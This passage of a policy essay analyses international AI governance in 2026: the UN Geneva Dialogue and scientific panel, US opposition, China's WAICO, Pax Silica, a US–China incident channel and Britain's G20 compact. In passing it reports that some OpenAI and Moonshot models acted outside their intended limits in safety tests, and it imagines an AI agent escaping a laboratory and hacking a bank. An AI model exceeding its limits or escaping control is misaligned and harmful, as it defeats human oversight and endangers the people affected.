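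Yoichi Iida, an adviser to the Japanese government, was more optimistic. He said Japan had been working with Southeast Asian countries, particularly Singapore, to compare the G7's Hiroshima framework with their regional one, and had found far more common points than gaps. Both speakers may be right, since voluntary frameworks can share broad aims while detailed requirements with the same name differ in what a company must do.

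Most speakers agreed that countries do not need identical laws, but they disagreed about how much those laws should have in common. Leonardo Cervera Navas, from the EU's data protection authority, wanted some basic safety and ethical rules to apply everywhere, as in aviation. An academic from Mexico wanted those minimum rules to be legally binding. Brazil's delegate insisted that interoperability must not limit a state's right to choose its own rules.

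Pakistan's delegate raised the hardest objection for Finlay, complaining that a few states and firms were setting the benchmarks for trustworthy AI, partly through national safety institutes in which most of the world has no voice. The delegate said the resulting standards would be "exported rather than shared". Finlay wants to strengthen those institutes. Linking them to the UN panel would answer Pakistan's objection only if countries outside the institutes' network gained a real say over the tests.

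Finlay closed with five takeaways, which overlapped heavily with her opening speech. They covered the lack of evidence behind safety frameworks, the need for a minimum baseline, the limits of interoperability, inclusion, and independent verification. She did not mention the disagreement over whether common rules should be binding.

### The co-chairs' summary

López and Tammsaar published their 18-page summary on 8 September, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), an analysis from New York University. They observed four areas of "emerging convergence", set out in UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*:

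1. AI holds great promise, provided that countries weigh its risks and build capacity as well as gaining access.
2. Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions affect which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI, so investment and cooperation are essential.
3. Human rights, and particularly the protection of children, "must be considered" throughout the life of an AI system.
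4. Governing AI takes cooperation between countries and with outside groups, and the UN is well suited to hosting it because every country belongs.

Finlay's proposal for coherence has the closest match, since the fourth area includes promoting "greater coherence and complementarity among existing initiatives". But that could refer to almost any initiative, from the G7's code of conduct to a regional training scheme, and the co-chairs do not single out the safety reports she wanted to connect.

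None of the four areas covers Finlay's proposal to link the testing institutes with the UN panel. Open science has only a distant counterpart in the second area, which includes knowledge-sharing and access to technology as help for countries that have too little of either. Finlay instead wanted infrastructure that would let outsiders check claims about AI.

Her speech fared slightly better than her essay. She had named children among those who needed precautionary action, and the Center on International Cooperation notes that protecting children stood out among the recurring themes. But "must be considered" is a weak phrase, because a company could satisfy it by discussing children's safety without changing anything.

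Governments had already committed themselves to scientific consensus-building when they created the panel in 2025, so that commitment was not a result of the Geneva meeting. The meeting drew 163 governments to hear the panel's findings, but it added little. According to the Center's analysis, one reason is that including every country gives the UN its legitimacy but also makes it harder for countries to agree on anything beyond the minimum they all accept.

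### The three temptations

Governments remained willing to talk, so the meeting passed the easier test that Komaitis had proposed the day before Finlay's essay. Komaitis had also warned governments against avoiding the subject of security, letting it take over the conversation, and treating the global South as territory for the great powers to compete over.

Governments largely avoided contentious subjects at the Geneva Dialogue. Its mandate already excluded military AI. A week after the meeting, Komaitis (2026) wrote in *The Internet Had a North Star* that mass surveillance, job losses and corporate monopolies had also received much less attention than safer subjects. There were exceptions, such as when France's delegate, in Finlay's session, referred to models withdrawn from the market as too dangerous for anyone to have, less than a month after the American order against Anthropic. Avoiding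 such subjects kept rivals at the talks, but Komaitis expects the disagreements to move to national capitals, company boardrooms and small groups of states, where fewer people have a voice.

This also kept security from crowding out everything else. The evidence on the third temptation is mixed. Komaitis thought developing countries' concerns about computing power, skills and economic opportunity had been politely acknowledged but kept apart from the main debate. But the co-chairs later devoted one of the four areas in their summary to those concerns. Developing countries had some influence over the summary, though it has little power.

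### What Finlay wanted by September

Finlay's demands had grown by 21 September. *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026), a Fortune article written with Bogantes Zamora, called for common rules. Several heads of AI companies had publicly asked for slower development the previous week. The chair of the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system, had also warned that so many institutions now relied on the same few AI models and cloud providers that one exploited weakness could spread rapidly.

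Finlay and Bogantes Zamora wanted developers to release new AI systems only after independent tests against agreed thresholds for what the systems can do. Developers would also have to publish their safety protocols, and incidents after release would be clearly monitored and reported.

None of Finlay's proposals from 1 July would have stopped a company from releasing a model. A threshold could, because it ties the decision to release a model to a test result. For example, if testers found that a model gave a beginner substantial help with a biological weapon, the developer would have to fix the problem before release. Such a rule needs someone to set the threshold and someone with the power to block the release. The UN doesn't have that power over companies, so the rule would depend on the governments of the countries where the developers are based or sell their products.

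The two writers then listed "no regret" actions that the UN could take immediately. Their claim that these actions carry no downside is too optimistic.

The first is a formal channel to bring the panel's evidence into the Dialogue before its next meeting. They write that scientists and diplomats currently have "no structured way to talk to one another". That is exaggerated, since the panel presented its report in Geneva and its co-chairs can brief the General Assembly. But a formal channel could oblige governments to respond, which a briefing does not. Governments might also use the channel to press the scientists for convenient findings, which is why many states had wanted to keep the two apart.

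The second is a common safety baseline grounded in human rights law. The UN would build it from existing texts, including engineering standards, the OECD's AI principles, the Hiroshima code of conduct, the promises AI companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit and UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics. Countries could add their own rules on top. Using existing texts would save years of drafting, but the Infosys example shows that the same words may refer to different requirements in different texts. The OECD and G7 texts also come from groups that exclude most countries, so Pakistan could object that this baseline was exported too. In Geneva, the Emirati adviser had warned that a single standard might become the lowest common denominator.

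Finlay and Bogantes Zamora also want a trust fund, similar to the one that supports the IPCC, to help governments, researchers and civil society groups with less money take part. Finally, they suggest that a few countries try cross-border regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under the supervision of regulators from more than one country. Financial regulators already do something similar. The sandboxes are the most practical of the proposals because a small group of governments could start them without waiting for other countries.

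Finlay had hoped in her essay that the Dialogue would produce a roadmap, and the Fortune article credits Geneva with having "handed us the roadmap". The four areas of convergence are closer to a list of goals, and most of the steps the article gives for reaching them are its writers' own.

### Who could take part

Participation depended on visas as well as money, and a trust fund could have covered only the travel costs. Geetha Raju of the Centre for Responsible AI, at an Indian Institute of Technology, had a speaking slot in Finlay's session but could not get a visa at short notice. A colleague delivered the statement and told the room why Raju was absent.

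Several civil society coalitions later asked for help with visas, according to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*. They also wanted the UN to confirm speakers at least two weeks in advance and to give people who could not take the floor another way to contribute. Two weeks' notice would be an improvement but may still be too short for many visa applications. Linda Bonyo, who runs a digital law organisation in Nairobi, objected to the location, saying that discussions of AI governance were disproportionately concentrated in Geneva, according to ITU's *Global Dialogue addresses AI risks and disparities*.

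Participants who got in could not easily tell whether they had made any difference. On 8 July, 180 people from civil society, universities, governments and companies met in Geneva to discuss what should follow. According to Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026), the breakout groups in one session concluded that international AI governance had created places to talk but was not open about how outside contributions shape the results. They wanted to move from "symbolic inclusion" to real influence for affected communities. In Finlay's session, for example, the priorities participants put on Post-it notes went to the session's leaders, who reported to the co-chairs, who wrote the summary, and participants had no way to track what happened to them.

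Komaitis similarly distinguishes consultation from collaboration. In his view, governments kept control of the decisions and treated companies, engineers and civil society as guests. This is a little harsh, since the head of a nonprofit co-led one of the four sessions. But inclusion also depended on who chose to come. Mahsa Alimardani of the human rights group WITNESS told Komaitis that some major frontier developers had stayed away. Google did send the head of its research division. At Évian, the companies had taken part without the public. Many of the public's representatives came to Geneva, but some of the companies they wanted to question did not.

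The coalitions also wanted the summary to include red lines, meaning uses of AI that governments should prohibit. Their list included biometric mass surveillance, social scoring, manipulative design, and AI that uses lethal force or makes weapons of mass destruction easier to develop. The four areas of convergence contain no prohibitions.

Some of these groups also disagree with Finlay's view that scientific consensus should come first. Participants in a session on red lines at the 8 July meeting wanted policymakers to draw on harms that rights groups had already documented, "rather than waiting for scientific consensus to act". Their argument is strong for harms that are already visible, such as sexual deepfakes, which governments can recognise as harmful without an international panel. The argument is weaker for risks that depend on what future models will be able to do, because documented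 cases are few and expert judgement matters more.

### McNeil on concentration

Bradley McNeil, a doctoral researcher at McMaster University, has a more basic objection to the UN's approach. The UN panel warns that a few firms and countries have too much power over AI, but the UN also wants poorer countries to adopt AI quickly, which would mean getting much of what they need from the same firms. McNeil argues in Tech Policy Press that spreading AI and reducing the concentration of power are "fundamentally different governance objectives", and that the UN may defeat the second by pursuing the first.

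McNeil traced the UN's statements on AI since 2019 and finds that officials treat its spread as inevitable. They ask how more countries can join the AI economy, but not whether joining on present terms is wise. The proposed global fund could make matters worse if companies contribute computing time, models and training instead of money, because the countries it helped would come to rely on those companies' products. McNeil also notes that a UN advisory body warned about concentration in 2023, but the warning was largely missing from the Global Digital Compact that governments adopted the following year.

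The four areas of convergence fit this account fairly well. They call for investment and access to technology, and nothing in them would limit a company's power. But they also include the point that access without capacity is not enough, which partly answers McNeil. A country with its own engineers and regulators is better able to bargain with a supplier or switch to another.

McNeil is unfair to fault the panel for not recommending reforms that would redistribute control, because its mandate does not let it recommend anything. The criticism applies better to governments and Guterres, who are free to propose such reforms. It also applies to Finlay, because more disclosure and a common baseline would make it safer to depend on the dominant companies, and countries might then depend on them more.

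### New York and the next Secretary-General

The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. On 16 October 2026 the president of the General Assembly appointed its co-chairs, Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea. They have a harder job than López and Tammsaar because they are supposed to work towards common understandings among governments. South Korea belongs to the network of testing institutes, so Cha is well placed to raise Finlay's proposal for a link with the UN panel. Moving the Dialogue to New York will address Bonyo's complaint about Geneva, but many participants will need American visas instead of Swiss ones.

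By then the UN should have a new Secretary-General. Guterres, whose term ends on 31 December, has been responsible for much of the UN's work on AI. In Geneva he announced a child safety pledge, a network for building AI skills, a global fund and a scheme for disclosing AI's environmental effects. In *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) say that building on these initiatives is a key task for his successor. A Secretary-General with other priorities could let them lapse, since they began as Guterres's announcements rather than as decisions by governments.

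The process for choosing the next secretary-general is much less inclusive than the Dialogue. The General Assembly appoints the secretary-general, but only on the recommendation of the Security Council, where a candidate needs nine of the 15 votes and any of the five permanent members can veto. One candidate, Rebeca Grynspan, is a former vice president of Costa Rica and heads UNCTAD, whose 2025 report the UN panel cited for its figure of 118 missing countries. She led the tenth informal poll on 30 November with 11 votes in favour and four against, according to leaked results in Xinhua's *UN Security Council holds 10th straw poll on secretary-general candidates* (2026). Two of the votes against her came from permanent members. On 4 December, ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026) reported that the Council still had not agreed on a candidate.

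## The United States, China and the limits of a universal forum

The UN Charter lets the United States and China each veto a candidate for Secretary-General, but their power over AI comes from together holding about nine-tenths of the computing power in the largest known AI clusters. If the other 191 member states agreed to limit how developers train frontier models and these two refused, the limit would apply to only about a tenth of that computing power. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Making China the elephant in the room*, quotes an analyst at the European Council on Foreign Relations who saw "not much space" for the other G7 economies to take the lead. Poorer countries such as Chad and the Maldives, whose ministers both spoke in Geneva, have far less room to do so.

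### Why Washington objects

The United States used to support a UN role in AI governance. In March 2024 it proposed a General Assembly resolution on AI that more than 100 countries co-sponsored. Harris (2024) said in *Statement from Vice President Harris on the UN General Assembly Resolution* that technology with global impact "requires global action". The Trump administration reversed this position. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* notes that the United States spoke out at a Security Council debate the day before the UN launched the Dialogue in September 2025.

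In February 2026, the US delegate said she was asking for a vote on the panel's members "with sovereignty in mind". She called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations record, and wanted the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. Later that month, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told an AI summit in New Delhi, "We totally reject global governance of AI." He argued that AI governance "must be local" because it should serve the needs of particular people (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*).

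The sovereignty argument is partly about who else belongs to the UN. The US delegate, Lauren Lovelace, said her country would not "cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday. She had some grounds for concern. Russia started the process that led to the UN's cybercrime convention. The General Assembly adopted the convention in December 2024, although human rights groups warned that it would help governments spy on their critics. Each state has one vote in the assembly, so countries with no AI industry could also support strict rules that would place little burden on them.

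Lovelace also said that these technologies would decide "economic and strategic competition in the twenty-first century". If American and Chinese developers both accepted a limit but only the Americans obeyed it, the United States could lose its lead. It is reasonable to fear this, because governments have no established way to check what a rival is training in its data centres.

Kratsios also argued that caution has drawbacks. He compared AI to nuclear power, which in his view the world abandoned for decades out of fear, and complained that the UN Dialogue maintained "a general atmosphere of fear". He also said that focusing on speculative risks "entrenches incumbents" and shuts out developing countries. That is plausible, since a company with a billion users can afford a compliance department and a start-up in Nairobi may not be able to. But accidents did much to turn the public against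 nuclear power, so its history also supports getting safety right early.

These are all better reasons to oppose a UN regulator than to oppose a scientific panel that cannot make recommendations. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, called it "a misrepresentation" to say that the UN was getting into regulation, according to NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*. American officials could answer that regulation often starts with shared evidence. Finlay's proposals give them some support, since she asked for scientific consensus in July and then, in September, for compulsory tests before release.

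The claim that governance must be local is harder to reconcile with the order of 12 June, which cut off Anthropic's customers in every country. Kratsios had told potential buyers of American AI infrastructure, "They build it; it's yours." That may be true of a data centre, but a country that runs a closed American model still depends on the company and Washington for continued access.

### American conduct in Geneva and elsewhere

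The United States had voted against the panel but sent a delegation to the Dialogue, at what Tanner and colleagues call "the working level". Katie Strickland, an adviser in Kratsios's office, spoke on the second day. She promoted American technology and did not attack the panel or the Dialogue in the part of her speech included in the automatic United Nations transcript.

Strickland said that voluntary cooperation with industry was "the only AI security approach agile enough" to keep up, because companies know the state of AI development and governments do not. Yet the Commerce Department had placed Anthropic under a mandatory order, which it had lifted a week earlier. Her point also supports Finlay's argument, since governments that know less than the companies have good reason to want independent evidence.

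The administration does sign international texts on AI. In February it joined China, the rest of the G7 and many other countries in endorsing India's "Delhi Declaration", according to Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*. It also leads Pax Silica, a group of countries that want secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, called for "innovation sovereignty" at the group's June summit, meaning that a country should be able to contribute to new breakthroughs without owning every part of the supply chain.

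Supporting the UN process evidently did not stop governments from joining Pax Silica, an American coalition. Ten partners joined that month, bringing it to 24 signatories. They included Costa Rica and El Salvador. Within two weeks, a Costa Rican minister was leading Finlay's session and a Salvadoran ambassador was co-chairing the whole Dialogue.

The benefits to members are less clear. Tanner and colleagues summarise a private expert discussion on 23 July in which several participants asked what Pax Silica had to offer without a public roadmap. Many of its signatories wanted reassurance that they would keep access to American frontier models. Pax Silica's first project is a system to speed up shipments of chips and minerals, starting with a trial in Panama's ports.

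### China's support for the UN

China voted for the panel and presents itself as a defender of the UN. Its ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, told the Dialogue that countries should uphold the UN as "the main channel", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026). In February, China's delegate had asked the panel to treat capacity-building, meaning help for countries that lack skills and equipment, as a "core issue".

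China gives up very little by supporting the panel, which cannot inspect a Chinese laboratory or recommend a limit on Chinese models. American opposition also makes China look cooperative by comparison. China's support may be sincere, but backing a measure that restricted its own companies would be better evidence of its intentions.

On 16 July, nine days after the Dialogue ended, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China had proposed a year earlier. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation, based in Shanghai, that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and promotes cooperation and global governance. The announcement does not mention a budget, voting rules or any duty on members to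 regulate AI.

President Xi Jinping presented WAICO the next day at the World AI Conference as an answer to "the call of the Global South", according to *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) by Xinhua, China's state news agency. Guterres, who attended, called it a "natural development" of an initiative Xi had announced in 2023. Guterres also said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", which is close to the title of Finlay's essay.

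The World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai drew representatives from 102 countries and international organisations and produced two action plans, one on cooperation and development and one on ethical governance, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026). The development plan covers eight areas, including computing power and security. In Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026), the hosts supported the UN panel and Dialogue "in playing their due roles" and said AI agents need clear limits on what they may decide. They also called for worldwide emergency arrangements against the misuse of AI by terrorists and criminals.

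### Who has joined WAICO, and why

Seven more countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University. By November there were 38 founding members and China's legislature had ratified the agreement, according to a Foreign Ministry spokesperson cited in *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* (Mchunu, 2026). The spokesperson said China was "taking the lead" in ratifying and would work to get the organisation running. WAICO had a treaty and a host by then, but apparently little else.

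The experts in the July discussion described WAICO as more of an "optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments, and this is their more serious criticism. They also said that it had no Western members and few African ones, but the point about African members does not hold up. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* counts 10 African states among the first signatories, more than a third of the total, and Togo, Sudan and Tanzania followed two weeks later.

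Tanner and colleagues think China wants to build "an alternative institutional structure" for AI governance. China proposed WAICO, hosts it and ratified the agreement early, so it is well placed to shape the organisation. But a government that sincerely wanted to help poorer countries might have done the same. A better test of China's motives will be whether WAICO ever publishes something that embarrasses a Chinese developer, such as a comparison by members showing that a popular Chinese model gave bad medical advice in Swahili.

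WAICO's appeal to its members is easier to explain. In the more than 1,500 written submissions the UN received before the Geneva Dialogue, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Indonesia's minister told the meeting that her country's principle was "capacity before compliance". Pakistan's minister asked for shared computing power and open-source models as well as "a voice in writing the rules". Both countries signed the WAICO agreement the following week.

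Finlay's three proposals are mostly about evaluation and evidence, so they suit the groups that ranked safety first better than the governments whose support she needs. Kratsios offered developing countries loans, technical volunteers and help for their own AI companies, and China offers models that anyone can download. A minister with a small budget may find either offer more useful than a better safety report.

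Some countries accept offers from both sides. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and signed the WAICO agreement in July. Thailand's minister told the Geneva meeting that his country had partnerships with "all major AI ecosystems" and invited others to try out governance ideas in Thailand. These countries might welcome a UN forum because they can join it without choosing a side.

The UN also convenes political and business leaders. The day after Finlay's essay came out, the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, announced a commission of about 44 members that brings together heads of state, UN officials and executives from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Its stated priority is the 2.2 billion people who are still offline, and its heads of state come from countries such as Rwanda, Namibia and Togo. The commission is more geographically diverse than the lunch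 at Évian, but its members hold similar kinds of positions.

### A channel for two

The United States and China also deal with each other directly. At a summit in Washington in September, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and planned a separate dialogue on AI for November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026). The summit produced no major breakthroughs.

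Expectations had been low. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*, published just before the summit, points to the two countries' different priorities, politics and business models. Trump had rejected calls to slow frontier development and written that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" But models from both countries, including some from OpenAI and the Chinese company Moonshot, had acted outside their intended limits during safety tests that summer, so each government had a reason to want a warning from the other.

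A channel like this could do more for safety in an emergency than a meeting of 163 delegations, because the governments using it have power over the companies involved, but it gives nothing to anyone else. If an AI agent escaped from a laboratory in California or Beijing and hacked a bank in Lagos, Nigeria would have no right to the information the United States and China exchanged.

Participants in the July discussion doubted that the General Assembly would achieve anything substantial unless the United States and China cooperated on specific problems, such as how to respond when an open-weight model causes an incident. One participant suggested that the UN could coordinate existing institutions. Even that role is insecure because the Dialogue's mandate covers only one more meeting.

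### The Manchester Compact

Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, which is larger than the G7 but smaller than the UN, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026). On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI.

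The G20 consists of 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union. It includes the United States and China, as well as Brazil, India, Indonesia and South Africa. Through the two unions, it represents about half of the UN's member states, though a government that speaks only through the African Union has much less influence than one with its own seat. The G20 is far more inclusive than the G7 but still small enough for leaders to negotiate in one room.

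The G20 has also agreed on AI before. In 2019, during Trump's first term, it endorsed non-binding AI principles based on the OECD's, with support from both the United States and China. Disclosure and independent checks would be more demanding for companies than those principles are. The G20 also works by consensus, so either country could insist on weaker wording, and G20 declarations are not binding.

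Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). But if the negotiations stall, Britain could end up with neither a compact nor a law, although it doesn't need other countries' permission to regulate the AI sold within its borders.

### Evidence without consent

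Finlay could concede most of this and still defend the UN panel, because scientists can publish evidence without any great power's consent. The best precedent is the IPCC, which has assessed climate science since 1990. Governments formally accept its reports, but doing so does not oblige them to cut emissions.

The IPCC's work has continued despite opposition from powerful states. In 2018 the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait stopped a UN conference from "welcoming" its report on 1.5 °C of warming, but anyone could still read and use the report. In January 2026 Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from the IPCC, and the other members carried on. The AI panel also began work despite the American vote against it, with two American scientists among its members.

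Evidence has not been enough to solve climate change. Annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are more than 60% higher than in 1990. But the IPCC's reports have had an effect where people could connect them to a law. In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court upheld an order for the Netherlands to cut its greenhouse gas emissions by at least 25% from their 1990 level by the end of 2020. The court relied on human rights law for its authority and used the IPCC's findings to work out how large a cut the state owed its citizens.

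A similar case about AI would be harder to win. The Dutch government could not easily dispute the IPCC's findings in court because it had accepted them. Governments do not accept the AI panel's report in this way, so they could more easily say that its findings are not their own.

AI is also harder to study independently than the climate. Scientists can measure carbon dioxide in the air without an oil company's permission, but they need the developer's permission to examine an unreleased model. Finlay's reply is therefore weakest for the closed systems that worry governments most.

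Shared evidence can still influence a great power indirectly. According to participants in the July discussion, Chinese AI law includes the categories of misuse, malfunction and systemic risk found in the international safety reports. No treaty required China to adopt them. The two powers may not enforce rules based on these categories equally well, but sharing them would make it easier to understand each other's incident reports.

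### Buyers and regulators

Finlay could also say that other countries can use the evidence when they buy or regulate AI. The nine-tenths figure refers to where the computers are, and most of the customers are elsewhere. Kratsios said that a billion people use the leading American AI platforms and that more than three-quarters of them are outside the United States. Companies would not want to lose most of their users, even though a share of users is not the same as a share of revenue.

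Medicines offer a precedent. Since 2001 the World Health Organization (WHO) has assessed drugs for HIV, tuberculosis and malaria and published a list of those that meet its standards. Countries with few inspectors of their own can rely on the list. The WHO cannot order companies to submit their products or let inspectors into their factories, but companies have a strong reason to do both because major international donors use the list to decide which drugs to pay for.

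A group of health ministries could do the same with medical chatbots by agreeing to buy only products that had passed a published test in their countries' languages. Companies that wanted the contracts would have to submit their products for testing, which testing institutes could carry out.

The comparison also shows that the ministries would need money to spend together. A small country that refused a popular model on its own might just go without it. Competition between the United States and China helps a little, because a buyer with two possible suppliers is in a better position to insist on a test. Participants in the July discussion noted that several firms were turning to Chinese models where American ones were less accessible or affordable.

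### Small agreements that grow

Finally, Finlay could reply that an agreement can start small and widen. Two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987 to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and by 2009 every UN member had ratified it. Scientific evidence about the ozone layer helped bring the first governments together, much as Finlay hopes evidence about AI will.

The treaty also gave outsiders strong reasons to join. Members restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out, and in 1990 they agreed on a fund to help developing countries pay for substitutes. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. This suggests the governments that put capacity-building first in Geneva were making a practical point, because poorer countries are more likely to accept safety rules that come with money and technology.

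The United States, then one of the largest producers of the chemicals, was among the first to sign. AI has no equivalent yet. Pax Silica is gaining members without China, and WAICO is gaining them without the United States, so their growth could deepen the division. Only the two powers belong to the channel for AI incidents. They could begin to widen it by sending other governments a summary of each incident, which would also give the UN panel evidence it cannot collect itself.
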